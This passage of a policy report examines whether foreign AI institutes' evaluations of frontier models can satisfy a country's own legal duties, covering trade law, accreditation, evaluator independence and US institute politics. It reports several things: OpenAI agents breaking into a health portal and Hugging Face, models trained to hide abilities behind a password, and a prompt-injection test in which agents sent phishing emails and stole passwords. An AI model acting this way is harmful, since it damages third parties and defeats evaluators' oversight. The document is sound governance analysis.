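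If "allow" has its ordinary meaning, a developer could meet a duty to allow independent evaluation by opening its model to UK AISI. But officials said that Australia's own AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS). If the bill names that institute, a British test will not satisfy the duty unless another clause recognises it.

In a letter to the prime minister on 12 October, Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, developed the idea, proposing that these evaluators have "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities. Companies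 that train their models outside Australia could meet the same requirements through the network of AI safety institutes and related organisations, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

This is about as close as any official body has come to proposing that foreign institutes' work should satisfy a domestic duty to have frontier models evaluated. The offshore route would for now cover nearly all the models that matter, even though it sounds like an exception, because the leading developers train mostly outside Australia and the government is still trying to persuade them to train there.

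The suggestion leaves several questions open. The international network is a forum for its members and has no inspectors to send, so a particular institute would have to do the work. For an American developer the obvious candidate is CAISI, which no longer publishes its research. "Related organisations" might include private evaluators, but it is unclear how they would qualify. It is also unclear whether the foreign evaluators would send their findings to Canberra for a decision, which would be reliance in the terms used earlier, or whether their presence in the company would be enough by itself, which would be unilateral recognition.

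Recent events give Australians a reason to be wary of the second. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for health statistics. OpenAI told the government in September by writing to a generic inbox that was checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). After that, ministers are unlikely to accept an assurance that a foreign institute was monitoring the developer. But a country with few frontier developers may get better evaluation from a foreign institute that already has people inside the company than by insisting on its own. UK AISI and its Australian counterpart already have an agreement on AI security, according to DSIT, the British science ministry.

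These may be fairly simple to reconcile. The bill could let the new regulator designate foreign institutes whose evaluations satisfy the evaluation duty, provided Australia receives the full results. It could still require companies to report incidents directly to Canberra in every case. Most of the wording could come from California's clause. But the committee's recommendations do not bind the government, whose November announcement left the question open.

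### What trade law asks of governments

Since 1995, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have had general duties concerning foreign rules and tests. The most relevant are in the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which aims to stop product rules from restricting trade more than necessary.

Article 2.7 requires a government to give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's technical regulations as equivalent, even if they differ from its own, provided it is satisfied that they adequately fulfil the objectives of its own regulations. It must consider the question in good faith, but it may conclude that the foreign rules do not adequately fulfil those objectives.

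Article 6.1, which covers results, is somewhat stronger. Governments must accept the results of other members' conformity assessment procedures "whenever possible", again provided they are satisfied that those procedures give an equivalent assurance. The two governments may need to consult first, especially about whether the foreign testers are competent and will stay so, and the importing country may limit its acceptance to designated bodies. Article 6.3 encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks. The EU and the US concluded one in 1998 that covers telecommunications equipment, among other goods.

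The agreement may not cover UK AISI's tests of frontier models, because it defines conformity assessment as finding out whether a product fulfils a requirement. UK AISI has no British rule to check a model against, so its report on a model's hacking ability may be excellent evidence without being the result of a conformity assessment procedure. A foreign regulator's assessment under a statute would fit the definition better.

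The other doubt is whether the model is a product, since the agreement does not cover services. When a person in Sydney sends a question to a model running in Texas, only messages cross the border, which looks like a service. A robot with a model inside it is plainly a product. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, falls somewhere between the two. A developer may offer the same model in all three forms. WTO members have never settled how to classify software delivered electronically. EU law leans towards treating models as products, since under the AI Act a developer can place a model on the market by offering online access to it, but this does not bind other members.

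If a hosted model is a service, the relevant text is Article VII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services. It lets a government recognise, by agreement or on its own initiative, the education, experience, licences or certifications that a supplier obtained in another country, or the requirements it met there. The article fits frontier evaluations awkwardly because it covers the authorisation of suppliers, while an evaluation tests a model. One could argue that a developer has "met a requirement" in A by putting its model through a mandatory evaluation there, although the drafters had professionals such as accountants and engineers in mind.

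Article VII places obligations on governments that have already recognised another country's evaluations, whereas Article 6.1 pushes governments towards recognition. If Canada recognised British evaluations on its own initiative, it would have to give other WTO members, including China, an adequate opportunity to show that theirs deserve the same. Canada could refuse, but only for a reason connected with the quality of the evaluations, because it may not use recognition to discriminate between countries. A government that wants to accept tests only from its allies should consider this before announcing its decision.

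Such a government would probably invoke national security. The agreements on goods and on services both let a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel, ruling on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. The US maintains that each state judges this for itself. General unease about frontier AI might not pass the panel's test. The agreement on technical barriers has no full security exception, although it lists national security among the legitimate aims of a regulation. It also lets members withhold information if they consider disclosure contrary to their essential security interests, which would cover most of the secret tests for biological weapons.

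Nobody is likely to use the WTO to force a government to accept a foreign AI evaluation. The WTO agreements let each government decide whether a foreign evaluation satisfies it, and the loser of a dispute can block the outcome by appealing, because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. Developers usually cannot rely on the agreements in domestic courts either, since US legislation rules it out and EU courts allow it only in narrow circumstances. The official in B therefore still needs a clause in B's own law. Trade law gives B a good reason to write one, and a reason to justify any refusal by the test's quality rather than the country where it was done.

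### The clauses compared

The last column gives the publicly known position in December 2026.

| Instrument | What it recognises | Who decides | Use for frontier model evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 39 | A foreign body's assessment in place of a notified body's, for high-risk systems only | The EU, by agreement with the other country, and then the authority that authorises the body | None: it does not cover the duties on general-purpose models |
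| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | An evaluation by a qualified independent evaluator, apparently including a foreign institute, as the external part of the developer's assessment | The developer chooses; the AI Office judges compliance | No public ruling known on a foreign institute |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(2) | Any adequate alternative to following the Code or a harmonised standard | The European Commission, case by case | No published decision known that rests on foreign assessments |
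| California SB 53 | Compliance with designated federal incident-reporting standards as compliance with California's | California's Office of Emergency Services | None: it does not cover evaluations |
| Australian committee's proposal | Evaluation through the network of AI institutes as meeting Australian duties, for companies training offshore | Left open | Not law |
| WTO technical barriers agreement, Article 2.7 | Another member's technical regulations as equivalent | The importing government, if satisfied | None known |
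| WTO technical barriers agreement, Articles 6.1 and 6.3 | Results of another member's conformity assessment | The importing government, if satisfied, or both governments by agreement | None known, though governments have used such agreements for other products |
| WTO services agreement, Article VII | A supplier's foreign licences, certifications or requirements met | The importing government, alone or by agreement | None known; its usual subject is professional qualifications |

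## Checking that the foreign tester is competent and independent

Even if B's law allows a foreign test to count, B's official needs to know whether the foreign tester is competent and free to report unfavourable findings about a developer. Officials who regulate toys or drinking water rarely investigate this themselves. They look for accreditation, which is an authorised body's formal confirmation that a tester or certifier is competent.

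### How a certificate becomes credible abroad

Suppose a laboratory in country A wants other countries to trust its measurements of lead in drinking water. It applies to A's national accreditation body (UKAS in Britain, NATA in Australia) and lists the tests it wants the accreditation to cover.

The accreditation body sends assessors, including someone who knows the subject, to check the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. They watch staff run the test and trace old results back through the records. They also check how the laboratory calibrates its instruments, estimates its margin of error and protects staff from commercial pressure. Usually the laboratory must also measure trial samples, and the assessors compare its results with known values or with other laboratories' results. If the laboratory passes, it gets a certificate that covers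 only specific tests, such as measuring lead in water by one particular method. Measuring lead in paint would need a separate assessment. The assessors return at intervals to check that the laboratory still meets the standard.

B still has no reason to trust A's accreditation body, so accreditation bodies review one another. A team from other countries examines A's body and watches its assessors at work. If the body passes, it can join an international arrangement whose members treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own.

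Until recently there were two such arrangements, both dating from 2000. ILAC ran the one for laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF ran the one for certifiers. Their members voted in 2019 to form a single organisation, according to *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page from the US accreditation body ANAB. The new organisation took over all the functions of both on 1 January 2026 and has one recognition arrangement covering everything the old ones did, according to NATA's *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026). Accreditations issued under the old arrangements remain valid during the transition, so an official may still see the ILAC and IAF marks.

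The principle, which UKAS describes as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", is a promise made by accreditation bodies and doesn't bind governments. B's regulator has to accept the certificate only if B's own law requires it.

The relevant standard depends on what the foreign body did. ISO/IEC 17025 would suit a laboratory that measures how often a model breaks into a simulated network. ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which use professional judgement to decide whether something meets a requirement, and might suit a team that reviews a developer's safeguards. ISO/IEC 17065 is for certifiers, who attest that a product meets a standard. If B wants only test data and will draw its own conclusions about risk, ISO/IEC 17025 applies.

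### What accreditation would prove about an AI tester

If a hacking-test laboratory held an ISO/IEC 17025 certificate, B could expect trained staff, written procedures and records good enough to reconstruct a result. The standard also requires a laboratory that declares a pass or a fail to document how it allowed for uncertainty, which would be very useful for a result like Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts.

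Showing that the test finds what it is supposed to find is much harder. ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory use its own method if the laboratory validates it. A chemist can do this by adding a known amount of lead to clean water and checking that the instrument detects it. AI testers can't validate a hacking test this way because they can't give a frontier model a known amount of hacking ability. They also have no settled reference method to compare a new test with. The best score anyone has obtained from a model shows only that it can do at least that well.

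Suppose a laboratory in jurisdiction A keeps perfect records, follows every procedure, and reports 5 break-ins out of 100 attempts. Another team, with better tools and more patience, gets 30 out of 100 from the same model. The first laboratory failed at elicitation, but an assessor who checked its work against its own procedures might find nothing wrong.

Weak elicitation lowers scores, so B should accept a low score only from a good tester, and low scores are the ones developers will want B to recognise. B can accept a high score from a mediocre tester once someone has ruled out cheating by the model.

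A model with a hidden ability may partly substitute for the chemist's prepared sample. Researchers have trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. An accreditation body could give each applicant such a model, without the password, and see who recovers the ability. Passing would be decent evidence of skill, although finding a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder than finding one that nobody knows about.

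### Who accredits AI testers, and for what

Most AI accreditation so far concerns management systems. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and keep records. Accreditation bodies in several countries, including the US and the Netherlands, accredit firms to certify companies against it. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained such a certificate from Schellman, a firm accredited by ANAB. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic manages AI risks systematically, but Schellman could award it without testing whether Claude could attack a network. No accreditation body is publicly known to have accredited a laboratory to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

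The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in Beijing in November 2026, is the most systematic comparison of countries. It grades 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. The grades are S (the highest), A, B, C and D. One indicator combines mutual recognition of certification with dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) got an S or an A on it.

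That figure is a poor measure of how many countries recognise each other's certificates because of how the grades are awarded. Membership of an IAF or ILAC arrangement counts only towards an S, which has five other requirements. A country that had joined and done nothing else would get a D. A country could get an A without joining if it had taken part in a joint investigation with another country, ruled on a foreign AI provider and set up a way to handle cross-border complaints.

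Another indicator, on independent verification, comes closer because it covers whether the national accreditation body accredits certifiers of AI management systems. Such accreditation is enough for a B. But the report publishes only the combined grades, so readers cannot tell which countries have it, and the indicator is about management systems, not testing. Comparing the grades for standards and testing is probably more informative. About two-thirds of the countries got an S or an A for setting AI standards, but fewer than 40% did for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and related testing. The report recommends starting with joint evaluations and only gradually exploring mutual recognition of results, which fits those numbers.

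### Could a foreign evaluator qualify under the new audit rules?

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The first sets up a public registry, which must open by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

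A foreign firm could apparently register, since the law defines an AI auditor as any "person, partnership, or corporation" that assesses AI on behalf of a third party, and sets no nationality or residence requirement. UK AISI fits this definition less well because it is part of a government department and normally tests models for its own government. A test of only a model's hacking ability might not be a covered audit. UK AISI would then not need to register, but it would also gain no status in California.

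B would learn little about an auditor's competence from its registration. Applicants submit a description of their services, any accreditations they hold and the basis for their claims of accuracy, and the registry must include a statement that California does not endorse them. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft as premature because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a registry without such standards would create distrust. The objection has some force, and a foreign official could easily mistake a registration number for a mark of quality. Still, the law requires auditors to report gaps in their access and to keep their evidence for ten years, which would help anyone checking their work later.

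California's other law, SB 813, is more selective. It requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which allows universities and non-profits to apply and again has no nationality test. Developers don't have to use a designated organisation. A completed audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

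Two clauses matter particularly to foreign applicants. The first says the agency should, where practicable, let them reuse audits and assessments made for "substantially similar requirements", so a British evaluator that had passed a UKAS assessment might not have to prove the same things again. It probably doesn't make a foreign test of a model count as a Californian one, because it concerns the requirements for designation. The second lets organisations protect "the national security of the United States" by blacking out parts of the documents they file. Britain's national security is not one of the listed grounds for doing this, so UK AISI would have to rely on another, such as public safety, to protect a secret test.

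Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits. A foreign evaluator could carry them out only if it met the statute's definition of an independent auditor, which may require an American licence. The work would suit a private firm better than a government institute, because the developer needs an auditor that will return every year to check its compliance with Illinois law, and UK AISI has no obvious reason to do that.

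The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 also calls for an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't entitle any foreign evaluator to do the audit. A company might be free to appoint a foreign evaluator, but the White House has reportedly asked for new models to be kept from UK AISI, so it might not welcome a British one.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and sees the Californian laws as groundwork for later requirements (MLex, 2026). If other states make audits compulsory, they may well copy California's definitions, which contain no nationality test.

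### Can the tester afford to report bad news?

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, needed OpenAI's help to investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run AI models for the inquiry, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news report on SB 813. The inquiry also used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but METR might struggle to repeat an inquiry of that size if OpenAI or another developer declined to provide credits.

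In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) treat dependence on a provider as a limit on an evaluator's independence even when nobody interferes. They argue that an evaluator must be free to make its own judgements, able in practice to run and repeat tests, and stable enough to continue. They ask whether it can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish freely, keep going as new models appear, and test aggressively without risking its access. When they classified who controls an evaluator's resources, they counted a charitable grant as the evaluator's own but free credits from a provider as only partly its own, because the provider can withdraw them.

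By that standard, almost every tester of a closed model is partly dependent, since only the developer can give access to it. SB 813 has the same difficulty because the agency must consider whether an organisation has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. A strict reading could exclude anyone who needs the company's servers to run a test. It would be more workable to consider whether the company can cut off access because it dislikes the results.

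The law is more permissive about money. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) prints both the final text and an earlier draft that also ruled out financial dependence. The final text allows payment at market rates as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. Companies pay their financial auditors this way, and someone has to fund the testing. However, a firm that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to please it even if every fee is fixed in advance. B should ask what share of the tester's income comes from the developer and how the contract sets the fee.

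Staff who move between developers and testers are harder to judge. UK AISI recruited its research director, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and the American institute hired Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. People with this background often know best how to bring out a model's full ability, so a ban on hiring them would make the tests worse. AB 1405 has a narrower rule that bars an auditor from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. It also forbids individuals to seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred the auditor from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor who hopes for an offer can wait until the audit is over, so B may want to ask for the longer period.

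The last thing to check is whether the tester has the right to publish its results, or at least to send them to B. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited, but doesn't require anyone to publish it. A developer could therefore mislead a foreign regulator by commissioning several reports and showing it only the most favourable. Suppose a competent tester has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and a developer hires three such testers, whose errors are unrelated. The chance that at least one of them misses the ability is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Even though each tester is honest, B is about twice as likely to receive a clean report as it would be if the developer had hired one tester and had to hand over the result.

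### Accreditation, peer review or approval case by case

Formal accreditation already has institutions and public rules, and one assessment can serve many countries. It would also give private firms and small institutes a way to prove themselves without belonging to a diplomatic group. But an accreditation body needs assessors who understand frontier AI, and most of those people work for the developers and institutes it would have to assess. Accreditation scopes also suit methods that stay the same for years better than ones that change often. Accrediting testers this early might also reward good paperwork and give a weak tester more authority than it deserves.

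Institutes could review one another instead. A visiting team could look through the logs, see how much effort went into elicitation and suggest tools that the hosts had not tried. This is probably the best available check on whether a low score can be trusted. However, reviewers may be tempted to be lenient, because they will want the hosts' cooperation in future and a government would take a public failure badly. Accreditation bodies face the same temptation when they review one another, but they have written criteria and long experience of such reviews.

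Membership of the Network cannot replace such a review. Adan and colleagues examined the published roles of all ten members in its three joint testing exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model itself. This doesn't prove that it couldn't run one, and its knowledge of fraud in Kiswahili may be more useful to some countries than anything the London institute could offer. But B would need different evidence before relying on Kenya's institute for a full test of hacking ability.

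Case-by-case approval lets B ask about the particular tester and test it wants to use. It is slow, requires some expertise in B, and gives politicians a chance to favour allies. Even so, it seems the best choice, at least while only a few testers do this work. B could approve a named tester for a named kind of test, accept accreditation as evidence of good records and procedures, and ask for a peer review of elicitation. If accreditation bodies later develop a credible test of elicitation, B could rely more on accreditation.

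### Questions to ask about one foreign tester

A tester's skill at elicitation matters most when the score is low. A tester that cannot send B an unfavourable report is unsuitable, however skilled it is.

1. Has this team run this kind of test itself, on models about as capable? Ask for earlier reports, and for who did what in any joint exercise.
2. If it is accredited, does the scope include the test in question? A certificate for management systems does not.
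3. How hard did it try to bring out the model's ability? Ask which tools it used, how long it spent, and whether the score was still rising when it stopped.
4. Has anyone checked its skill at elicitation, for example with a hidden ability or a visit from another institute?
5. What access did it have, and could the developer have withdrawn it because of the results?
6. Who paid for the staff and the computing, and how much of the tester's income comes from this developer?
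7. Did anyone on the team work for the developer in the past year, own shares in it or discuss a job there?
8. Can the tester send B its full report without the developer's consent, and will it disclose any other tests it ran on the same model?
9. Could it repeat the test next month if B had doubts?
10. Who can investigate or remove the tester if its work turns out to be bad?

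## Relying on institutes that serve national security

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees, but it answers to ministers, who may want different things from a test than a foreign regulator does. Since 2025 the British and American institutes have both moved closer to their countries' security agencies. The American institute has also taken on a duty to oppose foreign regulation of American technology, which makes it awkward for foreign regulators to rely on it.

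### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee in a letter (DSIT, 2025) that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Computer Weekly reported that he said the institute's work "won't change" and would protect British citizens and "those of our allies".

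AI Now, an American research group that often criticises AI companies, thought the change was more significant. It saw the institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. An institute that helped the armed forces use a model would have a reason to keep quiet about the model's weaknesses.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI was to represent American interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help ensure that the US dominated international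 AI standards. Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece on the Harvard Kennedy School's website, called the new name a sign of a deeper change, away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competitiveness. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Both readings are partly right. CAISI kept testing frontier models, but its duty to resist foreign regulation matters a great deal to foreign regulators.

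CAISI kept its duties on foreign regulation and American dominance of standards when it was renamed CAISSI, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. The new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 directing federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

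### What CAISI tests, and with what resources

The American institute, now called CAISI, made its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

These agreements let the government test models before release. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. Experts from across the government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements also support testing in classified environments.

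CAISI has much better access to AI models than most foreign governments could hope for. But almost none of its 40 evaluations are public, so a regulator in another country may know that CAISI has tested a model without knowing what it found.

CAISI also does this work with far less money than its British counterpart. Estimates of its budget differ because it has two sources of funds. The Associated Press counted only its annual $10 million. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, added half of a two-year $10 million loan, for a total of $15 million. The article reported that UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. In a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the researchers Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin likewise compared $15 million with almost $90 million. These figures are approximate because they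 come from journalists and commentators rather than government accounts.

Money probably affects the quality of the tests. Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found some that the companies left out or that it kept secret. Still, a foreign official should not assume that the institute closest to the developers has tested their models most thoroughly.

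An American decision about a model does not necessarily reflect CAISI's results. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and it delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, CAISI had only a peripheral role, although it seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline. Transformer attributed the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders. A foreign regulator that treated a US release as a sign that a model had passed CAISI's tests could easily be wrong.

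### When the tester's government has a stake

If CAISI finds a serious danger in an American model, publishing the finding might lead foreign governments to restrict the model, and CAISI has instructions to guard against foreign rules it considers unnecessary. Its staff may publish anyway, but state B, which is deciding whether to rely on CAISI, has to allow for this conflict of interest.

The conflict affects reassuring results more than alarming ones. Suppose B thinks an American model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and knows that an impartial institute would warn about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A clean report should lower B's estimate of the chance of danger from 50% to about 18%. Now suppose that political officials turn half of the institute's warnings into clean reports. A clean report would lower B's estimate only to about 39%, while a warning that was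 released would still raise it to about 89%, as before.

CAISI faces the opposite pressure when it tests a Chinese model, so B should be more cautious about a report that the model is dangerous and can put more weight on a favourable one.

Nobody has publicly shown that officials altered a CAISI finding, but the institute has little protection against it. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In October, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Former officials later told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that someone might alter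 or mute findings to suit the technology industry.

Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more funding. That could make its tests better and its warnings harder for other departments to ignore. This would also help foreign regulators, but only if they could still see the results.

UK AISI is also close to political power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. But Britain has not publicly told the institute to oppose foreign regulation, and British companies make few of the models it tests, so it has less reason to test them leniently. However, it depends on American developers for access to their models.

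### Narrower tests

B's law may cover risks that a security institute does not study. CAISI has a remit to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI could probably supply evidence on these, but B would need another source for much of the rest, such as loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code of Practice covers.

"Demonstrable" is open to some interpretation. After the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, it would be hard to argue that loss of control is purely theoretical. NIST has also issued guidance under CAISI's name on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation, so CAISI may be taking a fairly broad view of its remit.

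The UK AI Security Institute has narrowed its testing less than its new name suggests. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, published ten months after the renaming, still covered loss of control and effects on society. But a regulator concerned with discrimination in hiring would get little from either institute, and neither offers to test for it.

### What classification keeps from a foreign reader

CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, but other agencies can take part and some of the testing may be classified. B might therefore receive the full data, a summary without the sensitive parts, only the conclusion, or nothing.

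The summary may be the most dangerous of these because it can look complete. For example, the public part of a report might say that a model broke into a simulated network in 30 of 100 attempts, while in a classified test the same model used techniques known only to an intelligence agency and succeeded in 70. If B's limit is 50%, B would make the wrong decision based on the summary, even though every number in it was correct. B should ask the institute to confirm in writing that no classified result would change the public conclusion, which the institute could do without revealing how it ran the secret test.

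Sharing the data with B's security service would solve only part of the problem. Under intelligence agencies' "control principle", a country that receives secret information may not pass it on without the supplying country's consent. So B's security service might know that a model was dangerous while B's regulator could not use the evidence to justify a ban. The developer would have good reason to object to a ban based on evidence it could not see, and B's courts might agree.

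In 2010 Britain's Court of Appeal ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs about American intelligence on the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The White House said it was deeply disappointed, and in 2013 Parliament restricted the courts' power to order such disclosures. A regulator that relied heavily on secret American tests could face a similar dispute the first time a developer challenged one of its decisions.

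Testers also have an ordinary scientific reason for secrecy. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISI to test how models handle requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tried it on roughly 30 models, and the best were about 67% accurate. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes a Scale executive saying that the data must be withheld because models learn from tests that circulate widely. Withholding the data makes the scores more trustworthy for CAISI but harder for anyone else to check. A foreign institute could get around this by asking CAISI to run the questions on a model the institute had already tested in its own way.

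### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

Every full model assessment that CAISI is known to have published under that name is of a Chinese model, with American models for comparison. The White House's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish such evaluations. They are the best public evidence of how CAISI works and how far politics affects the results.

| Models and source | Main comparison with US models | Another finding |
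|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (NIST, September 2025) | Behind in performance, cost, security and adoption | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, against 8% for the US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (CAISI, late 2025) | Behind the leading models | Only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, May 2026) | About eight months behind | More cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
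| GLM-5.2 (CAISI, July 2026) | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Apparently harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models |
| Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026) | Well behind the leading models at hacking | Completed the most serious kind of exploit in 0 of 41 tasks, against an average of 20 for the leading models |

For the first report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. In one test, CAISI planted malicious instructions to see whether agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, would abandon the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on the American models, and some sent phishing emails or stole passwords in the simulation.

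That is a serious weakness, but the announcement gives only the ratio. The DeepSeek agents would have obeyed 12% of the time if the American agents obeyed 1% of the time, and 60% of the time if the American figure was 5%. B would need the underlying rates to compare the result with a threshold.

The 94% figure is also less informative than it looks because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. In its later report on GLM-5.2, CAISI pointed out that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however strong they are. A jailbreak test of DeepSeek's models therefore mainly measures how easily someone could misuse them through a hosted service, and gives little information about what a determined attacker could do with a downloaded copy.

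The lag in months is an odd measure for a regulator to use. CAISI combines results from many tasks into a single score, adjusting for each task's difficulty. A 400-point higher score means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model scoring 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time. The lag is how long ago American models had a similar score. That is useful for tracking international competition, but if American models were already over B's threshold eight months ago, a model that is eight months behind is probably over it too.

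A combined score can also hide differences that matter. In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI put the model's hacking ability at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average in the simulated 32-step attack, whereas UK AISI had earlier reported 16 steps for Opus 4.6. The results are from separate rounds of testing, so the comparison is rough. Still, a state mainly worried about attacks on company networks would do better to ask for the step counts than to use the combined score.

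Much of the criticism concerns how officials presented the DeepSeek results. Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) used the word "adversary" near the top. American AI is also foreign to readers in Brazil or Indonesia, who might reasonably doubt whether an institute whose minister talks this way would warn them as readily about an American model.

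The tests themselves seem more balanced. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than the American reference model on most of the benchmarks it compared. It also described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The last two findings didn't suit the administration, so they are modest evidence that CAISI's technical staff report what they find.

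The AI Security Institute has tested both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own hacking tasks, so readers can compare its results with CAISI's. Any other institute with enough computing power could download an open-weight model and run the public benchmarks. CAISI's most politically charged reports are therefore the easiest for outsiders to check. Its findings on closed American models, which most foreign regulators need more, are much harder to check because nobody can repeat the tests without the developer's permission.

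Even the reports on Chinese models may have stopped. According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing assessments in June 2026. But NIST released the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports in July, so the halt either came later or had exceptions. In August, Congress asked why publication had stopped. Guidance and benchmarks have continued to appear since then, but a foreign regulator can't use them to judge a particular model.

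### Closer reliance among allies

Supporters of the security role can argue that an institute without one would produce worse tests. Knowing how hostile states attack networks helps testers choose realistic tasks. Staff with security clearance can work on biological weapons questions that a university could not safely handle. Developers may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, to people used to protecting secrets.

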